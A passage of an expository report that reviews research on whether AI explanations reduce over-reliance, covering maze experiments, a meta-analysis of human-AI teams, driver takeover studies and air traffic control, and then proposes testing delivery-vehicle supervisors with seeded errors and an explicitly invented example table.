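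In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it often takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

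In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted path made no clear difference on the two smaller sizes but reduced over-reliance on the largest. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), which does not translate directly into a percentage of errors. A path written out as "left, left, up, right" contained the same information, but people would have had to trace every step on the maze to check it, and those who received it accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation.

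In another study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for solving a maze correctly than when they earned one cent. A company that pays supervisors by the number of alerts they clear could undo the benefit of a good display.

Over-reliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and it is a special case because a program that can mark the illegal step can also reject the answer without human help. Explanations are most valuable when the person can detect a mistake that the software cannot.

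### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. It compares such an explanation to a certificate in computer science, a solution that is hard to find but quick to check. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long search, but checking a proposed route takes only as long as following it. A list of the features that influenced a prediction doesn't allow this kind of check. Someone who learns that a forecast of reoffending was based on age and previous arrests still can't tell whether the forecast is correct.

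Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24, only three showed the same advantage, and in those three it also appeared without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, and five successes are not many. They also concede that checking can work in one direction only. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another valid path may exist.

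On this account, faithfulness matters little to the person making the decision. A path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way, because the person can see that the path works. Fok and Weld limit this claim to decisions about single cases, so it does not cover the engineers and borrowers who need to know the true cause of the AI's output.

The delivery vehicle's messages also differ in whether the supervisor can check them. "Stopped for a pedestrian" gives him nothing to check. A box drawn on the live picture around the supposed pedestrian, with the words "camera only", shows him where to look, and he may see at once that the box contains steam. By the same reasoning, explaining a forecast of distant weather would do little for a pilot who could not verify it in time.

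### When the person adds something

Whether a human check helps depends on how good the human is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

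When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than if the AI had worked alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, an AI identified birds correctly 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In the same set-up with fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

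Experiments with explanations did not have significantly better results than those without. Explanations may still help in some settings, because the results varied enormously between experiments, and an average over mazes, medical scans and loan applications could hide explanations that help in one setting and harm in another. But the finding does count against any rule that treats the presence of an explanation as a safeguard. A regulator would learn more by asking whether the supervisor can recognise a pedestrian on his screen more reliably than the software can.

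### In a moving vehicle

Participants in these experiments could usually take as long as they liked, but a driver who has to take over from an automated car has limited time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments on how long drivers take to resume control, reports an overall average of 2.72 seconds, with single-study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Many of these drivers would not have time to finish reading a five-second message before taking over.

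Short messages can still affect driving. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students spend about half an hour driving a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing. Those told only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that an announcement without a reason made drivers feel that the car was in charge.

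This is weak evidence, however. Of six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, only this one showed a significant effect. If none of the messages had any effect, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about 26 per cent of the time. The reported statistic corresponds to a probability of about 0.011, which is above the 0.008 threshold that a standard correction for six tests would set. Because the car braked for genuine hazards, the experiment also could not show whether a reason helps a driver notice a mistaken stop.

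In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford (2023) gave 39 people two simulated rides of about four minutes each. The car gave vague reasons on one ride, such as a "traffic sign" ahead, and specific ones on the other, such as a red light. One of the 22 explanations on the specific ride wrongly described a car as a van. Specific explanations made passengers want to take control more but did not significantly change how safe they felt. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) added a ride on which the specific explanations revealed many more errors, and passengers felt more anxious and less safe. Both papers report the same numbers of men, women and licensed drivers, so they probably describe the same 39 people and should not count as two independent results.

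Anxiety would be a reasonable reaction to a car that often misidentifies what is around it. But in the first paper the error did not affect the driving, so a passenger would have gained nothing by taking over. Passengers could not take over in either study, so the results don't show whether the explanations would have led them to intervene at the right moments. If a carmaker's messages were scored on how calm passengers felt, the carmaker would have a reason to hide errors.

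Trust in a system also doesn't show whether people would catch its mistakes. In the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, drivers trusted a car more if it explained its action beforehand, but not if it explained afterwards. The researchers also asked about preference, anxiety and workload, which don't show whether a driver would catch a mistake either. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier work in which even placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, had positive effects on people.

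Two findings on performance are more encouraging. In an experiment that Omeiza and colleagues cite, a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers by showing how uncertain the car was, without giving reasons. In a study that Omeiza and Kunze summarise, people who learned why the car had not done something else did better on a test of their knowledge of the car's behaviour than people given other kinds of explanation, except in near misses. The benefit was greatest in collisions and emergencies. Knowing how the car behaves is closer to catching its errors than trusting it is, but it is not the same.

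### Controllers who know the job

Professionals may use explanations better than volunteers do. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic: Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which calculates the best plans for several aircraft together. For any aircraft, the display marked the others that the program treated as limiting where that aircraft could safely go.

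The controllers used these marks to diagnose mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. Falcon also displayed its complete plans, and the controllers valued these but found them a lot to interpret. They trusted a program less when it repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft.

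This fits Fok and Weld's account, because controllers decide every day which aircraft matter and can quickly check the program's choice. It also fits the finding that people contribute most when they know the task well. But these are preliminary results from interviews and observation. No group worked without the display, so nobody knows how many of the mistakes the controllers would have noticed anyway. Over-caution is also less dangerous than a missed conflict.

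Too much detail remains a concern. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline on which controllers can replay how the program detected each conflict and chose its solution. Its developers intend it for training and validation because they expect so much detail to burden controllers during routine work. This judgement is sensible and agrees with the apartment experiments, but it does not come from a test.

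### How far the results carry over

Most of the controlled evidence comes from online volunteers who worked for a few minutes at a task they had never done. A trained supervisor has more knowledge and more at stake, and the maze study suggests that higher stakes make people check more. Takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators.

Other differences probably make the laboratory results too optimistic. The AI was wrong in 16 per cent of the reviews and 20 per cent of the mazes, so participants had reason to stay alert. A supervisor whose vehicles rarely make mistakes may go weeks without seeing one, and his attention may drift, as the Uber operator's did in Tempe. The reviewers also learned after each answer whether they had been right, whereas a supervisor may never find out that a stop he approved was unnecessary.

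### Testing with seeded errors

A requirement for oversight should therefore specify what errors people catch. The company would insert known errors into the decisions a supervisor reviews, then count how many he overrules and how many correct decisions he overrules by mistake. Clause C of the contract for supervisor messages covers whether he reads the screen correctly, and requirement R6 calls for a measurable gain in understanding. The inserted errors would test whether he then makes the right decision.

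The choice of comparison group matters as much as the count. One group should see only the camera picture and sensor readings, because Bansal and colleagues found that a plain display of confidence did as well as any explanation. The table gives invented results for three versions of the screen, each tested on 100 needless stops and 100 necessary ones.

| Screen | Needless stops overruled | Necessary stops overruled | Discrimination | Supervisors who felt well informed |
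|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and readings only | 60 | 10 | 0.50 | 55% |
| With "Stopped for a pedestrian" | 45 | 5 | 0.40 | 80% |
| With a box around the object and "camera only" | 78 | 8 | 0.70 | 70% |

The second screen would come first in a survey, but supervisors catch the fewest errors with it. The third screen is best, but it still leads them to overrule 8 of 100 necessary stops, and each overruled stop could send the vehicle towards a real pedestrian. The requirement needs a separate limit on overruled necessary stops, because no number of cleared junctions makes up for them.

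The number of judgements the test needs depends on the improvement the company claims. About 100 independent judgements of needless stops per screen give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 78 per cent. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent takes nearly 1,500 per screen. If each supervisor judges several stops, the company needs more judgements, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

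The errors should also be rare and unannounced. A supervisor who knows that half the stops in a test are unnecessary will examine every one, so the company should spread simulated stops over several weeks of ordinary shifts. His answers should not control a real vehicle. Some of the simulated stops should come with a false explanation, to test whether a convincing explanation can make him doubt what he sees. Other tests should involve mistakes that trigger no alert.

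Such a test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed. After the crash at the junction, the company could seed steam, but it might not have thought to do so before. It should add every new type of failure from its fleet to the test, and repeat the test when the software or the screen changes. If an explanation does not help supervisors catch more errors than they catch with the picture and readings alone, the company should take it off the screen and keep it in the log for the engineers.
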